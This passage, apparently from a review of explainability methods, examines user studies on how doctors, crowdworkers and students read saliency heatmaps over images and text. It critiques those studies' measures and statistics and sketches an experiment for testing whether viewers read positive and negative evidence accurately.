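The user can also switch quickly between separately trained versions of the network. A doctor should be cautious about a bright area that appears with only one version. However, none of the controls can show evidence against the disease, because the display's LRP rule leaves it out.

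Dyrba and colleagues report no test with clinicians, so it is unknown whether the controls improve diagnoses. They describe their approach as ready for discussions about how it might benefit doctors and what doctors would need.

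## Which displays have people read correctly in experiments?

Only an experiment can show whether a display helps a doctor or anyone else, and few researchers have run one that changes only how the heatmap is drawn. Some experiments measure which picture people prefer, others whether people think a heatmap fits an object, and a few whether people give a correct answer. People can like a picture that misleads them, so each result has to be interpreted in light of what the experiment measured.

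### Doctors choosing between heatmaps

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues tested clipping and outlines with five board-certified ophthalmologists. Two of the five assessed each retinal photograph independently:

1. The doctor looked at the photograph alone and graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy, or marked the image as ungradeable.
2. The doctor then saw two drawings of the same attributions side by side, with left and right assigned at random.
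3. The doctor chose the drawing that better supported the evaluation, and could give reasons, for example that one drawing "missed important features".

The doctors first compared two heatmaps on 87 images. One was linear and unclipped, and the other removed values below the 30th percentile and clipped those above the 95th. They preferred the linear heatmap by about 2 to 1. In the second comparison, on 51 images, they preferred outlines to the clipped heatmap, also by about 2 to 1. They had no time to compare the linear heatmap with the outlines.

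The doctors more often faulted the linear heatmap for missing important features and the clipped one for highlighting irrelevant features. Extra coverage did not help once a heatmap showed the essential features. When the doctors did choose the clipped heatmap, it was mostly because the linear one had missed something, as it had in the eye with severe retinopathy.

Outlines had a similar weakness in that they missed features more often than the clipped heatmap did. The doctors cited this in 31 of the 36 trials where they did not prefer the outlines. In the other trials, they liked the cleaner picture.

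Both comparisons test clarity, but they don't show that clipping in general is a bad idea. Clipping at the 95th percentile gives the strongest colour to one pixel in 20, five times as many as clipping at the 99th. The paper concludes that its settings were probably too aggressive. The clipped version also changed both ends of the scale at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of brightening weak pixels from that of deleting the weakest.

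The sample is also small. The first comparison produced 174 judgements, about 35 per doctor, and the paper's error bars were calculated as if these were all independent. If one or two doctors disliked busy pictures, the true uncertainty is larger than the error bars show.

A more serious problem is that the doctors judged a highlighted feature "irrelevant" if it didn't matter to the diagnosis, whether or not it mattered to the network. A developer would want to see the notch at the edge of one retinal photograph, even though it is irrelevant to a doctor. The doctors had also graded each photograph before they saw any heatmap, so they could have favoured whichever heatmap matched what they had already found.

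Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they should ideally have measured how accurately doctors diagnose with each display. They measured the doctors' preferences instead because they had no ground truth for the heatmaps. The doctors could also report that a heatmap had changed their diagnosis, but the paper doesn't give a count. The experiment therefore cannot show whether either display improves diagnosis.

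### The preferred picture and the helpful one

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) measured both preference and performance, and the results did not match. The paper presents a method that divides an image into connected shapes, some nested inside others. The method then estimates each shape's Shapley value, which is the shape's average effect on the score when a program adds it to different combinations of the other shapes. The study's 43 participants compared this method with Grad-CAM and with two other region-based methods, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP.

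Each participant worked through 20 photographs. For each one, they first saw a single heatmap next to a masked photograph that revealed only the most relevant area, and either chose the object from four options or answered "Not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. They then saw the whole photograph, the correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two heatmaps that gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation".

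| Method | Objects identified | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | Not given |

Participants did best with Grad-CAM, although its small lead over MorphoSHAP could be due to chance. But they chose Grad-CAM's heatmaps least often of the three methods with published preference shares, and an experiment that asked only for preferences would have ranked it far behind.

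The preference question is hard to interpret because it combines clarity and accuracy, and a heatmap can be clear without being accurate. Participants were told to look for highlighted regions that picked out the relevant pixels without being too broad, and most people would take "relevant" to mean "on the object". A crisp dog-shaped patch would do well even if the network had relied on the grass.

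The guessing task doesn't test the drawing either, because participants could recognise the object from the visible part of the photograph and ignore the colours. The four heatmaps also came from four different methods, so they differed in their numbers as well as their appearance. The study gives almost no evidence about any of the four criteria, but it is a good warning against relying on preference.

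Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. It reports that accuracy differed significantly between the methods and concludes that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the object. That cannot be true relative to Grad-CAM, which scored higher. The paper also says MorphoSHAP imposed the lowest cognitive load because participants decided fastest with it (a median of 6.78 seconds), but the differences in time were not significant. Some of the figures are also puzzling. The paper reports 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 images each would produce 860, and the three published preference shares add up to about 100% without PartitionSHAP.

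### Do viewers use differences in intensity?

Proportional colours are only useful if viewers pay attention to how strong a colour is. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, by Zhao, Li and Berger, provides some evidence that they do. The study used Grad-CAM maps with values from 0 to 1 and drew them in three ways:

- A mask shows the area above a threshold and nothing else.
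- A contour drawing has five lines, each of which joins points of equal value.
- A heatmap gives every value its own colour, from dark red for low values to bright yellow for high ones.

Of the 90 participants, 49 came from an online recruitment service and 41 were students. Each saw only one type of drawing, in 60 trials. Each trial showed a photograph with an object outlined, along with nine drawings of the same map that differed in their threshold, lowest contour or colour limits. Participants were asked to select every drawing that captured the object well, and the researchers counted how many of the nine each person accepted.

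The researchers also measured how well each map overlapped with the object. They took the region where the map's values were above the midpoint of their range, then divided the area it shared with the object by the total area the two covered together. People accepted more drawings as overlap increased. In the study's statistical model, an extra 0.1 of overlap went with about 0.85 more accepted contour drawings and 0.80 more heatmaps, but only 0.44 more masks.

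Responses to a photograph of a polar bear show why. The map had two strong areas, on the upper and lower body, with a weaker area between them. One participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps and apparently treated the weaker areas as less important. Another participant saw the same map as masks and accepted only three. A mask shows everything above the threshold the same way, so the bear appeared as two separate pieces.

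Viewers seem to need only a few levels of intensity for this task. Zhao, Li and Berger found no significant difference between heatmaps and contours, although people who used contours reported slightly more mental effort (an average of 5.6, against 5.0 for heatmaps). The result supports showing strong and weak relevance differently, but it doesn't show that people notice when one area has exactly twice the relevance of another.

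The study also separated maps that covered too much from maps that covered too little. An "overestimating" map covered at least 75% of the object, but at least 75% of its strong area lay outside the object. An "underestimating" map had at least 75% of its strong area on the object but covered at most 25% of the object. On average, people accepted 3.59 of the nine drawings of overestimating maps and 2.41 of underestimating ones. For the overestimating maps, the averages were 4.24 for contours, 3.90 for heatmaps and 2.63 for masks.

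The researchers' explanation is that people forgive a poor fit as long as the map covers the object. Contours and heatmaps make this easier because viewers can discount the weaker areas outside the object. Discounting them is sensible with a Grad-CAM map, since its weaker areas do have lower values. But part of the gap may come from the maps rather than from people's tolerance, because the count also depends on how many of the nine settings fit the object.

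This appears to contradict the ophthalmologists, who preferred a heatmap that missed features to one that showed too many. Two things may explain the difference, though nobody has tested either. First, the clipped retinal heatmap showed one pixel in 20 at full strength. That part worked like a mask, so the doctors could not tell which of its pixels to discount. Second, the tasks were very different. An outlined polar bear is one large object, while a damaged retina has many tiny features, and a false one could suggest disease.

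Changing the colour limits of the heatmaps had a smaller effect than one might expect. Moving the lower limit mattered most. When the two limits moved apart by equal amounts, people's judgements hardly changed, so colouring the whole range from 0 to 1 led to similar answers to colouring a narrower range with the same midpoint. This result may not hold for long-tailed pixel attributions, because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth and rarely have a few extreme pixels that leave everything else blank.

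The study measured agreement rather than correctness, because whether a map "captures" an object is a matter of judgement. It tested clarity and, indirectly, proportionality. It could not test balance because none of the maps had negative values.

### Colour maps, accuracy and confidence

A colour map that should work better in theory may not help readers. In March 2025, Labarta and colleagues tested three colour maps with 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. The colour maps were blue–white–red, coolwarm and cividis, which was designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. The heatmaps came from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME, which changes parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Each participant saw heatmaps from one method in all three colour maps.

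For each of 16 images, participants decided whether the network's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could work. Their mean accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing, but their mean confidence was 73%.

The other scores, a recall of 0.696 and a specificity of 0.332, suggest that people tended to give the same answer whatever they saw. If the paper counts a correct prediction as the positive case, people accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. There is also no sign of a skilled minority, since individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.102 and pure guessing on 16 questions would give about 0.125. Yet 58% of the participants described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced.

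The paper reports that accuracy did not differ between colour maps. This is unsurprising because accuracy was close to chance, and a task that nobody can do cannot show which display is better. The statistical tests it cites for this claim compare people with and without visual impairments rather than comparing colour maps. The task also requires much more than reading colours, because a heatmap can show exactly where the evidence was without showing whether the prediction was right.

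Among the participants, 78 reported a visual impairment. They were about as accurate as the others but found the task harder. The next table gives the size of the gap as a rank-biserial correlation, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every unimpaired participant had the advantage over every impaired one:

| Colour map | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue–white–red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
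| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

A value of 0.30 for confidence means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the unimpaired person is more confident 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The gap between the groups was wider with cividis than with blue–white–red.

However, the p-values cast doubt on this comparison. The paper's table lists 377 unimpaired and 78 impaired participants for every colour map. With groups of that size, a correlation of 0.46 should have a p-value far below one in a million, but the paper gives 0.0016 for confidence with cividis. The standard formula for the test suggests that the cividis and coolwarm results are based on only about 110 people in total, if the proportion with impairments was the same. The blue–white–red results fit the full groups. The wider gaps for cividis and coolwarm may therefore come partly from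 smaller or different samples, and the paper doesn't test whether the gaps differ from one another.

Only 55 of the 78 impaired participants reported colour blindness, and cividis wasn't designed for the low vision and other problems of the remaining 23. Cividis is also a sequential map with no visible zero, which is a drawback for any LRP or LIME maps with negative values. The experiment can't separate the effect of accessibility from the effect of losing a visible zero.

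We can learn little about clarity or proportionality from the results, because nobody had to find the strongest area or compare two colours. The results do show that confidence is a poor measure of a display, since people can feel fairly sure of answers that are no better than guesses.

### Reading the value behind one colour

The closest thing to a direct test of precision comes from heatmaps over text, which colour each word by its relevance. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English sentences each, with every word on a background between white and red. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The colours were random, so if a participant had read them perfectly, the ratings would have depended only on the colours.

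Colour had by far the strongest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Except near the top of the scale, a stronger red led to a higher rating. So people mostly read the heatmap correctly, but several other things also influenced their answers:

- Longer words received higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- The same red received a lower rating when more of the other words in the sentence were stronger.
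- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings, probably because participants thought these words ought to matter.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time, but not of a word's rank within its sentence. In another experiment, they replaced the random colours with relevance from Integrated Gradients, and both word length and rank had an effect.

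The participants' comments suggest that many compared colours instead of reading values. One saw four levels of red in a sentence and gave a 3 to a word that seemed to have the third darkest. The researchers think people lacked a fixed idea of the strongest possible colour. A legend might provide one, but the researchers did not test this. Some participants also treated a very pale colour as no colour at all, although the underlying scores had no such gap. Long-tailed heatmaps are prone to the same failure of clarity, which occurred here in a display with only a handful of coloured areas.

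Neighbouring colours also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected ratings from 100 people on sentences from Wikipedia. With random colours, people underrated the importance of a word next to an unrelated, more strongly coloured word. But when the word on the left belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York", its importance could raise the rating of the word being rated. The researchers found both effects again with relevance values from SHAP, though in different positions. They also confirmed the effect of word length.

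A viewer can misread a heatmap that passes the redrawing test for precision, because a change in one pixel's colour may affect how strong its neighbours look.

### How far do the text results apply to images?

Jacovi and colleagues caution that their results strictly apply only to English text and the kind of display they used. Some of the effects have no counterpart in pictures, which have no words or reading direction. Others probably occur there too, because viewers of a photograph also have opinions about what should matter and see each colour next to others. Two parts of one animal might influence each other like two words in a phrase, but this is speculation.

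The effect of word length needs more careful interpretation. Each letter had the same width in the experiment, so longer words had larger coloured areas. This extra area was misleading because every word had only one relevance value, regardless of its length. In a heatmap of pixel attributions, however, the larger of two patches with the same colour does hold more relevance, so viewers are right to be influenced by its size.

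The same problem arises when a program colours a whole region according to its total relevance. If two regions each have a total of 8, but one has 100 pixels and the other 400, they get the same colour, and the larger one has four times as much ink for the same evidence. If people react to area in pictures as they do in text, they will overrate the larger region. Dividing each total by the number of pixels before colouring would give both regions equal ink, but a viewer who wanted to compare the totals would then have to take area into account.

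Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. They corrected the colours with a statistical model of how people over- or underestimate them, which reduced the drift in ratings over time. They also replaced the heatmap with a bar chart, which removed the influence of word length, presumably because the length of a bar doesn't depend on the length of the word.

Neither colour correction nor bars transfer directly to pixels. A colour correction for images would need thousands of ratings of coloured patches in many surroundings, and one bar per pixel would mean 50,176 bars, too many to read. Bars could still show the totals for a few regions, or P and N for the whole image. The text experiments make it plausible that people would read such bars more accurately than colours, but they used one bar per word in a short sentence and did not test how well people compare positive with negative evidence.

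### No experiment on totals

No published experiment seems to have asked people to estimate P relative to N from a heatmap of an image, or to read the relevance of a given pixel. Balance is therefore untested, and the evidence on precision comes from experiments on text.

*The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2026) studies how values are read from coloured maps in general, but it uses a simulated reader. The simulation matches each pixel's colour to the closest colour in the legend and reads off the value between the labelled ticks. It assumes that the smallest colour difference people can notice is about 2.9 units on a standard colour-difference scale. Black and white are about 100 units apart on such a scale, so a grey colour map has at most about 35 distinguishable shades.

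Grey therefore did poorly in the simulation, even though it is nearly proportional. The colour map gist_ncar, which runs through many distinct hues, did best. Prism, which repeats similar colours in different parts of the scale, came last. If real readers behave like the simulated one, developers choosing a colour map must trade precision against proportionality, as they do with rainbow maps.

An experiment on balance and precision would be fairly easy to run, because random relevance works as well for images as it did for text:

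1. Generate maps with known values of P and N, including some in which one sign is concentrated in a few pixels and the other is spread thinly.
2. Draw each map in several ways, for example linear, clipped, and linear with printed totals, and show each participant only one type of drawing.
3. Ask how many units of negative evidence there are for every 10 units of positive evidence, and what the value is at a marked pixel.
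4. Compare the answers with the stored numbers.

Both questions have a correct answer, unlike a question about preference. The maps would not belong to any photograph, so participants couldn't rely on what they know about dogs or boats. The maps with thinly spread evidence would be the most interesting, because they would show how much viewers underrate evidence that is too faint to see.
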